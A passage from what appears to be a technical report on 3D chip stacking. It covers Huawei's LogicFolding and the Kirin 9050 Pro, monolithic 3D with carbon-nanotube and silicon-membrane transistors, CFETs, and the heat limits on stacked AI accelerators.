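A split block also needs far more vertical connections, spaced closely enough that a signal can go almost straight down. If the bonding pads are much farther apart than the wires in the chip's top metal layer, signals have to travel sideways to reach a pad, and the extra wire cancels the gain.

Tingbo He defines a "gear ratio" as the pitch of the hybrid bonds divided by the pitch of the top wires. Huawei's engineers found that a ratio of 1 is ideal and that a ratio below about 3 works in practice. In a typical logic process, the top wires have a pitch of 720 nm, so the bonding pitch needs to be about 2 µm or less.

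| Hybrid bonding | Pitch | Connections per mm² | Ratio to 720 nm wires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, Clearwater Forest server processor | 9 µm | 12,000 | 12.5 |
| TSMC in 2026 | 6 µm | 28,000 | 8.3 |
| TSMC, about 2029 to 2030 | 4.5 µm | 49,000 | 6.3 |
| Huawei, 2026 phone chip | 1.5 µm | 440,000 | 2.1 |
| Huawei, 2027 phone chip | 1 µm | 1 million | 1.4 |
| Huawei's target within three years | 0.72 µm | 1.9 million | 1.0 |

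The Intel figure comes from the technology site gentic.news, and the Huawei figures are the company's own. By Huawei's rule, the pitches TSMC and Intel offer are fine enough for stacking whole blocks but too coarse for splitting a block. AMD's choice to stack whole blocks therefore suits the bonding its supplier sells.

Huawei reaches its finer pitch by bonding whole wafers. The usual method for logic is to pick up finished dies and place them on a wafer one at a time, which is accurate to about a micrometre. Wafer bonding can build on lithography's alignment methods, which are much more precise, though Tingbo He lists stress, polishing and bowed wafers among the problems engineers had to solve. But bonded wafers need matching dies of the same size, and the manufacturer can't remove bad dies before bonding, which affects yield.

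Even a 1.5 µm pitch allows few vertical connections per gate. Huawei reports 50 million in its chip, of which 10 to 15 percent carry signals and the rest mostly supply power. That is one signal connection for every few thousand transistors, which is enough for the paths that benefit most from stacking but far too few for designers to place each gate freely on either layer.

### What Huawei claims for LogicFolding

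Huawei has a strong reason to try this. Its chips come from SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, which has no access to the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns. Epoch AI expects SMIC to be unable to exceed the transistor density of a 5 nm-class process until at least the end of the decade.

Tingbo He presented the company's answer, called τ (tau) scaling, at a conference on circuits and systems in May 2026. τ is a characteristic delay, which engineers can define for a transistor, a circuit, a chip or a whole data centre. He proposes measuring progress by this delay instead of by transistor size, and dividing the delay by a factor α each year. He puts α at about 1.3 for phones and at up to 10 for AI systems. Dennard's rule predicted how a given shrink would affect speed and power. τ scaling makes no comparable prediction, because α is whatever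 improvement engineers achieve, so it is better understood as a design target than as a law of nature.

LogicFolding, Huawei's method of splitting blocks over two layers, is the part with measurable results. Huawei first used it in a phone chip that it called Kirin 2026, and compared it with the flat Kirin 9030 Pro of 2025. The May paper reports three main gains "at a fixed device node", meaning without a newer manufacturing process:

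- Transistors per footprint rose from 155 to 238 million per mm², which Huawei rounds to 55 percent. The exact ratio is 1.54.
- The top clock rate of the fastest processor core rose by nearly 13 percent, from 2.75 to 3.1 GHz.
- The "power efficiency" of that core improved by 41 percent.

Some reports describe the third item as a 41 percent gain in efficiency, and others as a 41 percent cut in power. Efficiency is performance divided by power, so a 41 percent gain means the same performance takes 1/1.41 = 0.71 of the old power, a saving of 29 percent. If power falls by 41 percent at the same performance, efficiency rises by 69 percent (1/0.59 = 1.69).

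Huawei's later papers show that the figure refers to lower power. In July, He posted a second version whose abstract calls it a "reduction in power consumption at equivalent performance". TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper* uses the same wording, although TechSoda's account of that version keeps the word "efficiency". The September paper again gives 41 percent less power and names the benchmark, a set of slices from common phone applications. The voltages also support this reading. According to TechSoda, the core's supply voltage fell from 1.1 to 0.9 V, and (0.9/1.1)² is 0.67, so the lower voltage alone saves 33 percent of the switching energy. That is more than the 29 percent that the other reading would imply.

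The 41 percent power reduction applies to one processor core, though the abstract might suggest it covers the whole chip. The core also can't achieve that reduction and a 13 percent higher clock rate at once. When it matches its predecessor's benchmark score, its clock rate is 9 percent lower.

### Where the power saving came from

The September paper also gives results for other parts of the chip. Huawei ran each part first at its predecessor's performance and then at its own top speed.

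| Part of the chip | Power at equal performance | Performance at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest processor core | 41% less | 18% more |
| Graphics processor | 58% less | 42% more |
| Neural processing unit (NPU), which runs AI models | 66% less | 141% more |

Tingbo He explains the savings by comparing a chip to an office worker who spends more energy on commuting than on the job. Wires use more energy than gates, so shortening them cuts the larger share. That explains part of the savings, but according to the paper, lower voltage saved more than shorter wires did. The processor core's power fell to 0.59 of the baseline, and lower voltage accounts for a factor of 0.67. The remaining factor is 0.88, so shorter wires, fewer buffers and any other changes to the core together saved about a further 12 percent.

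The voltage could fall partly because shorter wires left more time in each cycle and partly because the new core needed fewer cycles for the same work. Huawei's figures don't show how much of the reduction in cycles came from folding and how much from a better core design.

Huawei also added hardware to the NPU. The old NPU had one large core and two small ones, while the new one has four large cores. More cores can do the same work at a lower clock rate and voltage, an approach designers have used since the mid-2000s. When the new NPU runs at the old one's performance of 29 trillion operations per second, its clock rate is 63 percent lower and its voltage is 0.55 V instead of 0.85 V. The lower voltage alone would reduce the energy per operation to 0.42 of its old value. The measured figure is 0.34, so everything else together cut the remaining energy by about 19 percent.

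That extra hardware needs more silicon. The NPU's power fell by 66 percent and its power per square millimetre of footprint fell by 73 percent, which implies that its footprint grew by about a quarter. Across both layers, the new NPU may have up to 2.5 times as much silicon as the old one, and at full speed it is 2.4 times as fast. A flat chip with 2.5 times the NPU area could have achieved much of this gain, but it would have needed a larger die and longer wires.

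The processor core is a better test of folding. Its footprint fell to 62.5 percent of its old area, so its two layers contain at most 1.25 times as much silicon as before. The signal processor (DSP), which handles data such as sound and images, used 25 percent less power in its first folded version. Huawei measured a 47 percent saving in the silicon for the 2027 chip, which has a finer pitch. This supports the company's view that folding can bring further gains after the first version.

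### What the finished chip contains

Huawei did ship the chip, launching it as the Kirin 9050 Pro on 7 September 2026 in a folding phone, the Mate XT 2 (TechNode, 2026). It also appeared in the Mate 90 Pro Max on 1 October. *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones* (Chu, 2026) lists other chips, the Kirin 9030 and 9035, for the two cheaper Mate 90 models.

Kurnal Insights, a chip analysis firm, published photographs of the silicon on 30 September. 凤凰网's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), a Chinese news report on the photographs, describes two dies, each 11.13 by 10.84 mm, or about 121 mm². One holds mainly computing logic and the other mainly SRAM. One would expect identical sizes from wafer bonding. Fifty million connections on 121 mm² correspond to a pitch of about 1.55 µm, so Huawei's figures are at least consistent with each other.

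Geekerwan, a channel that reviews hardware, had a laboratory cut open Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro. According to Bùi's summary of that work, *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, the upper die is made on SMIC's N+3 process and the lower one on the older N+2, though neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. Each major block spans both dies. In the fastest processor core, most of the units that carry out instructions are on the upper die, and the core's caches are on the lower die, directly below the circuits that load and store data. The graphics processor, the NPU and the modem have the same arrangement.

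Huawei has therefore split its blocks, but mostly along the line between logic and memory. Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, questions how much logic the chip really stacks, given that the lower die is mostly cache and input/output circuits. The chip's structure falls between AMD's cache stacks and folding as Tingbo He defines it, in which gates of the same critical path sit on both layers. The May paper describes this first version as "deliberately conservative", with folding only on selected paths. Placing a cache directly under the units that use it is a sensible first step because it shortens some of the busiest wires on the chip. Huawei reports that folding raised the operating frequency of its SRAM by more than 40 percent.

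About 80,000 TSVs carry power and outside signals through the lower die to the upper die. The manufacturer has to leave empty zones around them, and these take up about 8 percent of the lower die's usable area.

Huawei's figures for the finished phone don't isolate the effect of folding either. The company advertises a 42 percent gain in overall performance, but TrendForce (2026) reports that the baseline is the 2024 Kirin 9020, so the gain includes a year of improvement from before stacking. According to 凤凰网, the research firm Bernstein called the chip an underrated breakthrough and estimated that it had cut Huawei's lag behind Apple's phone chips from about four years to three.

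### Why density per footprint is not a finer process

Huawei calls the result an "equivalent" transistor density and aims in the long term to match the density of a 1.4 nm process. The comparison covers only the number of transistors above each square millimetre of footprint, not what those transistors can do or what they cost.

Two full layers of Huawei's current logic would hold 2 × 155 = 310 million transistors per mm², almost the same as the 313 million that TechInsights estimates for TSMC's N2. But N2's transistors are smaller, take less charge to switch and can work at a lower voltage. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, found that SMIC's N+3 matches the density of TSMC's N6, which is three generations behind N2. If each generation cut power by the 25 to 30 percent that TSMC promises for A14, N2 would do the same work with 34 to 42 percent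 of the energy N6 uses.

By comparison, Huawei's processor core uses 59 percent of its old power after folding, which makes up a good part of the difference but not all. The NPU, at 34 percent, appears to close the gap completely, but it does so by using much more silicon for the same work, and a designer with access to N2 could do the same. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a significant efficiency gap between the unfolded predecessor and its global competitors.

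Huawei's way of calculating density also makes its figures unsuitable for direct comparison with other manufacturers', though they are useful for comparing Huawei's own generations. Huawei uses the formula 2/(gate pitch × cell height), where gate pitch is the distance between neighbouring transistor gates and cell height is the height of a row of standard circuits. It doesn't count the transistors on the finished chip, where such circuits fill 68 percent of the area. Epoch AI puts N+3 at 113 million transistors per mm², while Huawei's figure for a chip on that process is 155 million.

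SemiAnalysis has objected that dividing by footprint raises the density figure further. According to TechSoda, the same method would give AMD's MI450X about 460 million transistors per mm², well above Huawei's target for 2031. Dividing by the total area of both dies instead gives the Kirin 9050 Pro about 119 million per mm², less than the 155 million of its unstacked predecessor. The smaller footprint saves space in the phone, but the factory has to process about twice that area of silicon.

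Still, the gains from the first fold compare well with the current gains from shrinking transistors. TSMC promises 1.2 times the density and up to 30 percent less power from its next full step, from N2 to A14. Huawei reports that folding a processor core gave 1.54 times the density and 41 percent less power, without better lithography. Clock rate also rose faster than in recent years. Huawei's phone processors gained only 0.15 GHz between 2023 and 2025, then 0.35 GHz in a single step.

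Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A but lags 38%* also gives the density claim some independent support. It reports that N+3 is 38 percent less dense than Intel's 18A, so a gain of 1.54 times would bring it to 95 percent of 18A's density per footprint. Other companies seem to see value in the method, since Bloomberg has reported, according to Downing, that Qualcomm will license the patents behind it.

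### Huawei's roadmap after the first fold

The larger question is whether Huawei can repeat the gain. Epoch AI reads Huawei's published roadmap as showing density rising from 238 million transistors per mm² in 2026 to 292 million in 2030, or about 5 percent a year, then jumping to 400 million in 2031.

Epoch AI explains the slow years by arguing that two layers can at most double the flat density, to about 310 million, so Huawei will spend this period folding more of each chip. The teardown suggests another reason, which is that the second layer already covers the entire chip, but much of it holds input/output circuits, TSVs and SRAM on an older process. Moving the lower die to a newer process would raise the density without changing the bonding.

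SMIC's next process, N+4, should be about 20 percent denser, which would raise the limit for two layers to roughly 370 million. To reach 400 million, Huawei would still need a third layer, a process beyond N+4, tighter circuit layouts or some combination of these. It hasn't said which. The May paper also gives a less definite timeline, with density rising "toward 400 MTr/mm² and beyond" between 2026 and 2035.

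If Huawei does reach 400 million in 2031, its density per footprint will have grown 2.6-fold in six years, or about 17 percent a year. Doubling every two years, as in the best period of Moore's law, would have given eightfold growth. Epoch AI thinks the 2.6-fold growth would let Huawei keep pace with the density of TSMC's best flat chips until 2030, though with worse power efficiency, yield and cost.

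Speed may improve more steadily than density. Huawei plans clock rates of 3.39 GHz in 2027, 3.71 GHz in 2028 and 4 GHz in 2029, an increase of 8 to 9 percent a year. Over two years, that is slightly more than the 10 to 15 percent TSMC promises for the step to A14. Huawei has silicon for the 2027 chip, but the later two exist only as designs. These gains depend on a finer pitch and on folding more paths, so they should slow once the bonds are as close together as the wires they connect, which Huawei expects within three years. The company wants to shrink the pitch further, to 480 nm, so that the bonds can reach lower and denser layers of wiring.

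Tingbo He also describes several unsolved problems. Each bond and each TSV adds resistance and capacitance, so folding a path makes it faster only if the shorter wires save more delay than the vertical connection adds. Huawei has achieved this for memory and for critical paths in phone chips, but the remaining paths have shorter wires, so folding them would save less. Two bonded wafers also differ more from each other than two spots on the same wafer do. A path through both may have fast transistors on one wafer and slow ones on the other, so the designer has to allow extra time. Design software for flat chips doesn't handle such paths well, and Huawei is using its own preliminary tools.

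### From phone chips to AI accelerators

Huawei won't use LogicFolding in its Ascend AI accelerators until the Ascend 990, which it plans for about 2030. It is trying the technique on phone chips first because they use perhaps 10 watts, compared with hundreds for an Ascend, and because small dies are much easier to stack with a good yield.

The energy saving may also be smaller in a data centre. Tingbo He points out that data movement uses more than 80 percent of the energy in a large AI cluster. Much of that movement is between processors and memory or between accelerators, and folding the logic does not shorten either route.

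Stacking logic on logic can even make the memory wall worse. A second layer of arithmetic doubles the operations but doesn't lengthen the die's edge, where HBM connects, so each operation gets half as much data. Training and prefill could still benefit, but decode for a single user would be no faster. Huawei accepts this argument, and its plan for the 2030s combines folded logic with memory bonded to the face of the chip. The plan also moves the power supply and optical connections away from the edge.

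By then Nvidia will probably be stacking logic too. Its roadmap schedules the Feynman generation for 2028, two years before the first folded Ascend. Epoch AI describes Feynman as reportedly using 3D-stacked dies on TSMC's A16, a 1.6 nm-class process. On that basis, it estimates that Feynman will have more than 500 million transistors per mm² of footprint, nearly four times the 137 million of an unfolded Ascend on N+4. The finer process and the second layer each account for a factor of about two.

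The estimate assumes that Feynman has two layers of logic, both made on A16. Epoch AI notes that the two dies could come from different processes, as they do in AMD's MI450X. An A16 die on an N3P base would still have about 475 million transistors per mm², so the choice of process barely affects the count. The lower die's function matters more. If it mainly holds cache and input/output circuits, as the lower dies of AMD's accelerators and the Kirin 9050 Pro do, Feynman would gain room for arithmetic on its upper die, but its arithmetic capacity per unit of footprint would rise by much less than the transistor count suggests.

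## Can further transistor layers be built on the same wafer?

Huawei's first folded chip has only one signal connection between its layers for every few thousand transistors. Monolithic 3D, in which the factory builds a second layer of transistors directly on top of the first, could provide hundreds of times as many connections. But making good silicon transistors requires temperatures that would ruin the wiring already on the wafer, and engineers have been trying to solve this problem since the 1980s.

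### Why the connections can be so dense

A factory makes a flat chip by forming transistors in the surface of the wafer and then adding many layers of metal wiring, joined by short vertical connections called vias. In a monolithic 3D chip, additional transistors sit above some or all of this wiring, and the same kind of via connects them to the circuits below. Srimani, Radway and colleagues put the pitch of fine vias at less than 100 nm in *Ultra-Dense 3D Physical Design Unlocks New Architectural Design Points with Large Benefits*. At 100 nm, a square millimetre has room for 100 million connections, more than 200 times as many as at the 1.5 µm pitch of Huawei's bonds.

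Monolithic 3D has much thinner layers, as well as the precise alignment that lithography allows. Factories can only etch and fill holes up to a certain ratio of depth to width, so a connection through thick silicon has to be wide. *Hyperdimensional Computing Nanosystem* (2018) gives a typical pitch of about 10 µm for TSVs, which run through a whole die.

### The temperature budget

To make a transistor, a factory dopes the silicon, adding impurities that control how it conducts. The impurities only work after heat has moved them into the right places in the crystal. According to *All WSe2 1T1R resistive RAM cell for future monolithic 3D embedded memory*, this typically takes 600 to 1,000 °C, while copper wiring and the insulation around it can't withstand more than 400 °C. The bottom layer's transistors can be heated this much because they are made before the wiring, but every layer above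 has to stay within the 400 °C limit.

The silicon itself is another difficulty. A wafer is a single crystal, but silicon deposited on top of insulation forms many small grains, and the boundaries between them impede current. In the 1980s researchers began to recrystallise such films with lasers. *Single-Grain Gate-All-Around Si Nanowire FET Using Low-Thermal-Budget Processes* lists the problems with this method: grains of random size, boundaries in unpredictable places, and a narrow range of laser settings that spared the circuits underneath.

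Engineers now have three main ways around the limit. They can make the upper transistors from a material that needs less heat, transfer a ready-made silicon crystal onto the chip, or build two levels of transistors before adding any wiring.

### The SkyWater chip

Carbon nanotubes, cylinders of carbon one or two nanometres wide, need less heat. In December 2025, engineers from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, the University of Pennsylvania and MIT presented a chip with nanotube transistors that they had made at SkyWater, a US contract manufacturer. Carnegie Mellon University's *Technical Session at IEDM* (2025) calls the chip's circuits the first from a foundry to combine memory and logic in monolithic 3D. The chip has ordinary silicon transistors at the bottom, with nanotube transistors and resistive memory (RRAM) among the wiring above. RRAM stores a bit as the high or low resistance of a thin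 film and keeps it without power. No step after the silicon layer went above 415 °C, which is slightly over the usual limit. The process belongs to the 90/130 nm generation, which was leading-edge about twenty years ago.

Most of the benefit comes from freeing space on the silicon. Each RRAM cell needs a transistor to select it. In a flat chip, these transistors fill the silicon under the memory, so the logic has to go beside it. If nanotube transistors above the memory select the cells instead, the logic can go underneath. In a 2023 design study based on SkyWater's process, Srimani and colleagues used this space to fit eight computing units into the footprint that held one in the flat design. They also split the memory into eight times as many banks to supply the units with data.

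The published gains rest on very different kinds of evidence. The table uses energy-delay product, which is a task's energy use multiplied by its running time.

| Gain | What improves | Evidence | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | Read bandwidth and compute throughput | Tests of the 2025 chip | Flat chip with silicon logic and RRAM, at equal footprint and latency |
| 5.7 to 7.5 times | Energy-delay product | Full chip layout from 2023, simulated | Flat chip with the same footprint and memory |
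| Up to 12 times | Performance on AI workloads, some derived from Llama models | Simulations of chips with more layers | Flat chips |
| 100 to 1,000 times | Energy-delay product | Projection | Flat chips |

Stanford University's *Researchers unveil groundbreaking 3D chip to accelerate AI* reports that the chip outperforms flat ones by "roughly an order of magnitude", but that figure combines hardware tests with simulations, and the tests alone support a factor of four.

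Four times the throughput in the same footprint is still a large gain, and the comparison is fair because the flat chip also has RRAM. In their design study, Srimani and colleagues found that simply folding an existing flat design over two layers, the approach closest to Huawei's, improves the energy-delay product by at most about 1.4 times. Huawei's 41 percent power saving at equal performance corresponds to 1.7 times, but Huawei also made other changes to the core. Larger gains require changing the architecture, as Srimani and colleagues did by adding computing units.

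The gain from placing nanotube transistors above the memory depends on how much memory the chip holds, because only the area under the memory becomes free. The gain was 6.8 times for one image-recognition network with 128 MB of memory, but there was none with 12 MB. The vias must also be close together, because every memory cell needs its own connections to the transistor above it and has to grow if the vias are too far apart. Spacing the vias 1.3 times as far apart did not reduce the gain, but at 1.6 times little or none was left. Weaker transistors mattered less, as the nanotube transistors could deliver 40 percent less current than planned without reducing the gain.

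Adding a second pair of memory and logic layers raised the gain for the same network from 5.7 to 6.9 times, but further pairs raised it only to 7.1, because the network didn't have enough work that could run in parallel. The gain approached 23 times for one stage of the network that splits up more easily. Large language models have far more parallel work, so their gains would probably level off only with more layers.

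However, the technology is still far from a data-centre accelerator. The 2023 design runs at 20 MHz and holds 64 MB, so storing 100 GB of model weights would take about 1,600 such chips. Nanotube transistors from the foundry have also shown instability when exposed to air and when voltage is applied over time. *Overcoming Ambient Drift and Negative-Bias Temperature Instability in Foundry Carbon Nanotube Transistors* (2024) addresses both problems.

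### What a thousandfold gain would require

Energy-delay product (EDP) is the energy a chip uses for a task multiplied by the time it takes, so speed counts as much as energy savings. A chip that uses 2 joules and takes 3 seconds has an EDP of 6 joule-seconds. A chip that does the same task with 1 joule in 1 second has an EDP of 1, a sixfold improvement, although it only halves the energy. A 1,000-fold improvement could mean about 32 times less energy and 32 times less time.

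An improvement in EDP could also come with almost no energy saving. In the 2023 design study, energy fell by 1 percent, and nearly the whole gain came from finishing sooner. Using almost the same energy in 1/5.6 of the time means drawing about 5.6 times as much power while the chip runs. Eight flat chips sharing the work would improve EDP in much the same way, but they would take up eight times the area. Energy per operation and cost per operation are therefore more useful measures than EDP for a company that already spreads its models over thousands of accelerators.

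The thousandfold figure is more than ten years old. Sabry Aly, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *Energy-Efficient Abundant-Data Computing*, presented it as a gain in energy efficiency, while Stanford University now describes it as a target for EDP. It rests on several assumptions:

- The chip holds all the data a program needs. Srimani and colleagues write that the large gains in earlier studies came mostly from moving external memory onto the chip, which gave the 3D chip far more on-chip memory than the flat one.
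- Many layers of logic and memory alternate. Designs from 2018 had a dozen or more, while the SkyWater process adds one layer of nanotube transistors and one of RRAM to the silicon.
- Nanotube transistors are fast and efficient enough for the main logic. The simulations ran nanotube processors at 4 GHz and the silicon ones at 1.3 GHz. In the 2023 design, nanotubes only select memory cells.
- RRAM or a similar memory can take over from DRAM. *Memory Wall is not gone* (2026) objects that such memories keep most of their drawbacks when stacked, so a chip would still need several kinds of memory. RRAM wears out with repeated writing, which suits it better to model weights than to the KV cache.
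- The program moves a lot of data for each calculation. Decode with small batches does this, but prefill and training mostly do not.

The first assumption matters most for AI because no monolithic chip is close to holding a large model. The original simulations also compared against a processor with ordinary DRAM, a weaker baseline than an accelerator with HBM.

### How DARPA's 2018 forecast turned out

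The Three Dimensional Monolithic System-on-a-Chip programme (3DSoC) offers a way to check forecasts of this kind. The US defence research agency DARPA funded it, and the SkyWater process grew out of it. *DARPA Picks Research Teams for Post-Moores Law Work* (Feldman, 2018) lists Stanford, MIT, Georgia Tech and SkyWater as the participants. SkyWater puts the budget at 61 million dollars. According to DARPA's *3DSoC*, the programme aimed to beat leading-edge chips by more than 50 times using an old manufacturing process. The comparison was between a 3D chip at 90 nm and a flat one at 7 nm.

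element14's *World's first 3D nanotube* gives the detailed targets: 50 million logic gates, 4 GB of memory, and 9 million connections per mm², which corresponds to a pitch of about 0.33 µm. The connections were to carry 50 terabits per second at less than 2 pJ per bit. The solicitation, as Semiconductor Digest quotes it, set the final demonstration for 3.5 years after the start, or about the beginning of 2022. Feldman gives the programme's length as 4.5 years.

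Manufacturing went fairly well, though slowly. In July 2019 Max Shulaker of MIT showed a wafer from SkyWater's factory with a layer of nanotube transistors and a layer of RRAM. Yu (2024), in *Lab-to-Fab Monolithic 3D Integrated Carbon Nanotube Transistors*, reported that memory with nanotube transistors matched memory with silicon transistors from the same factory in read power, write energy and endurance. Memory and logic did not work together until December 2025, three to four years after the programme was due to reach its goal. SkyWater's process also comes with a design kit, so other engineers can design chips for it.

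Nobody had shown the 50-fold gain by 2026. The measured fourfold gain is relative to a flat chip at a similar node, and seven process generations separate 90 nm from 7 nm. At the old rate of scaling, density quadrupled every two generations. A 7 nm chip would probably outperform the 90 nm 3D chip on most tasks, although slow external memory could reduce its lead substantially.

DARPA may also have confused two measures when it set the target. Feldman reports that in Stanford's simulations the 90 nm 3D chip had a 35- to 75-fold advantage in energy-delay product (EDP), which is energy use multiplied by running time. In its solicitation, DARPA asked for more than 50 times "the performance at power". At equal power, energy use falls in proportion to running time, so a chip with a 50-fold advantage in EDP is only about 7 (√50) times as fast.

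Meanwhile, competing memory systems improved. The programme's 50 terabits per second equal 6.25 TB/s, while Nvidia's Rubin gets 22 TB/s from HBM beside the processor. Rubin is a far larger device, and HBM4 still uses more energy per bit than the 2 pJ target, but designers can buy HBM4 now. The current projections of 100- to 1,000-fold gains warrant strong scepticism because some of the same researchers made them, and they again depend on simulating chips much more complex than any the researchers have built.

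### Stacking real silicon at Illinois

Nanotubes might not be necessary if engineers could put a silicon crystal on a finished chip without heating the chip much. Qing Cao's group at the University of Illinois reported a way to do this in *Nature* in 2026. *A new way to build chips* (O'Boyle, 2026), the university's account, describes the method.

The group starts with a separate donor wafer, dopes its silicon heavily and evenly, and removes a membrane of it at most 10 nm thick. All the high-temperature steps therefore happen before the silicon reaches the chip. A roll laminator then presses the membrane onto the wafer that holds the finished circuits, and the two bond at no more than 200 °C. The membrane is so thin that it bends to fit the surface below, which avoids the gaps that can form between two stiff wafers.

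An ordinary transistor needs different doping in different regions, which the factory would have to add after the transfer, at more than 600 °C. The Illinois group instead made junctionless transistors, which have the same heavy doping throughout. Silicon doped this heavily conducts by default, but the film is thin enough for the control voltage to clear the charges out and switch the transistor off.

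The group built three layers with 625 transistors each and connected them into logic circuits and SRAM cells. The main advance is that the transistors carried about as much current as standard ones made at high temperature, and at least three to four times as much as monolithic transistors made from other materials. Others have stacked more transistors. *Three-dimensional integration of two-dimensional field-effect transistors* reports two layers with over 10,000 each, made from molybdenum disulphide, a material that forms sheets a few atoms thick.

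Van Gerven (2026), in *Silicon goes vertical with rollable transistor layers*, reports that the stacked design takes up as little as a third of the area of the flat equivalent, which is what three equal layers provide. This density gain would be especially useful for SRAM, because TSMC's SRAM cell has not shrunk since N5. The Illinois group spread the six transistors of one SRAM cell over three layers. O'Boyle adds that vertical connections could be 10 to 100 times as dense as those in bonded chips.

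The group's yield of 98 to 100 percent is impressive for a university laboratory, and O'Boyle reads it as a sign of strong industrial potential. But commercial chips need a far lower failure rate than these results demonstrate. If 98 percent of transistors work, only 89 percent of six-transistor SRAM cells do (0.98⁶ = 0.89). Even a perfect result on 625 transistors can't rule out a failure rate of about 1 in 200, and a processor with billions of transistors can tolerate very few failures per billion.

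Nield (2026) points out in *New '3D' Computer Chips Could Extend Moore's Law, Study Shows* that the transistors also need higher voltages than normal. The extra switching energy could cancel the energy saved by shorter wires. The group is preparing to move the process to an industrial foundry. SkyWater's nanotube process took about seven years to get from the start of 3DSoC to a working combination of memory and logic, so commercial processors with stacked silicon membranes look unlikely before the 2030s.

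### Complementary FETs

The large chipmakers are focusing on a less radical form of stacking. Digital logic uses two types of transistor, n-type and p-type, which switch on at opposite control voltages. Pairing them, a design called CMOS, saves power because one of the two is always off when the circuit is idle. Chips have so far placed the two types side by side, but a complementary field-effect transistor (CFET) puts one on top of the other. Intel proposed such a transistor in 2019, according to an article by its engineers reproduced by StatNano (2022).

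A CFET largely avoids the temperature problem. According to StatNano (2023), the factory builds both types of transistor in a single process. It can therefore finish the hottest steps for both before it adds the copper wiring. Etching and connecting such a tall, narrow structure is harder, because the wiring has to get past the upper transistor to reach the lower one.

CFETs could halve the size of an inverter, the simplest logic circuit. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Intel, Samsung, and TSMC Demo 3D-Stacked Transistors* (2023), the density of processors in general should nearly double. Unlike Huawei's folding, a CFET would also bring the transistors within each logic gate closer together. But this doubling can happen only once, because CMOS has only two types of transistor to stack. Increasing density further would require either building more CFET layers, under the same temperature limit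 as before, or bonding finished CFET dies together.

All three leading manufacturers had demonstrated CFETs by the end of 2023, but on a small scale. Two years later, *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* (Wong, Koch and Chiang, 2026), a review of the December 2025 IEDM, still highlighted a result with 1,000 CFETs. In June 2026 IBM announced a stacked-transistor technology called Nanostack, which *NanoStack* (Schilling, 2026) identifies as a CFET process. IBM calls it a 0.7 nm technology, a label like other node names, and expects it to allow at least another decade of scaling, according to *IBM breaks sub-1nm barrier with 3D nanostack transistor platform* (Chen, 2026). IBM develops manufacturing processes but doesn't produce advanced chips in volume, so a foundry would have to adopt Nanostack before it could be used in volume production.

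TSMC's roadmap is the best indication of when CFETs will arrive. Neither A14 nor A13, the process planned for 2029, comes close to the doubling of transistor density expected from CFETs, which suggests that TSMC won't mass-produce CFETs before 2030. AI accelerators would adopt them some time after that, so for the rest of this decade their designers will have to add layers by bonding.

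## Does heat limit how many layers can be used?

Bonding a second layer of logic onto an accelerator doubles the transistors per square millimetre of footprint, but the cooler still touches only the top of the stack, so each layer adds power without adding cooled surface. An 800 mm² die that uses 1,000 watts has a heat flux of 1.25 W/mm². A second identical layer raises this to 2.5 W/mm², and four layers raise it to 5 W/mm². By contrast, under Dennard's rule, a die could hold twice as many transistors at the same heat flux.

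Data centres cool most of their AI accelerators with cold plates, which are metal blocks that press against the top of the package and have liquid running through them. According to Tom's Hardware's *The data center cooling state of play 2025* (2025), existing cold plates can handle a heat flux of about 1 W/mm². The supplier CoolIT has shown one that handles just under 2 W/mm², and Accelsius, another supplier, claims 3 W/mm² for a plate in which the liquid boils. If each layer produces 1.25 W/mm², even a plate that handles 3 W/mm² can cool only two layers.

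Flat chips have already used up much of this margin. Mo and colleagues report that Nvidia's Vera Rubin sustains at least 1.34 W/mm² in production, and they kept their own DRAM-on-logic designs below 0.8 W/mm². These figures are averages over the chip, and power density in the busiest circuits can be much higher.

### Why the layer furthest from the cooler runs hottest

Heat flows only from a warmer place to a cooler one, and the temperature difference is proportional to the heat flux. The ratio of the two is the thermal resistance, in degrees per W/mm². In a stack cooled from the top, the heat from every layer has to cross the resistance R between the top layer and the coolant. The joint just below the top layer carries the heat of all the layers beneath it, the next joint carries the heat of one layer fewer, and so on. For n identical layers that each produce q watts per mm², with a resistance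 r at each joint, the bottom layer is hotter than the coolant by

n × q × R + q × r × n(n − 1)/2

The first term grows in proportion to the number of layers and the second roughly with its square. Chen, Lofrano and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond HBM-on-GPU*, model a microbump joint as a layer 13 µm thick that conducts 3.6 watts per metre and degree, which gives r = 3.6. If R is 40 and the coolant is at 40 °C, a single layer runs at a plausible 90 °C:

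| Layers at 1.25 W/mm² each | Heat flux | Top layer | Bottom layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 W/mm² | 90 °C | 90 °C |
| 2 | 2.5 W/mm² | 140 °C | 145 °C |
| 4 | 5 W/mm² | 240 °C | 267 °C |

In a two-layer stack, nearly all the extra heating comes from the cooler's resistance, so a better cooler helps both layers. The joints between layers matter more in tall stacks. Twelve joints have a combined resistance of 43, slightly more than the cooler's in this example, and would make a logic die under twelve layers of DRAM run 54 °C hotter. *A3D-MoE* describes this effect in a 2025 design that places a 12-layer HBM stack on a logic die.

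### Why DRAM tolerates less heat than logic

DRAM stores each bit as a charge on a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, faster at higher temperatures, so the memory has to refresh every cell by reading and rewriting it at regular intervals. The memory can't deliver data from cells while it is refreshing them.

*Thermally-Aware System-Technology Co-Optimization for AI Systems*, by Ray, Karfakis and colleagues, assumes that HBM's refresh rate doubles at 85 °C, which reduces bandwidth by 9 percent and makes each access 24 percent slower. At 95 °C the rate doubles again, and the total bandwidth loss reaches 27 percent. Logic doesn't have this problem and can slow its clock when it gets too hot. The paper sets the limit for logic at 95 °C, so a temperature that is still acceptable for a processor already slows the memory bonded to it.

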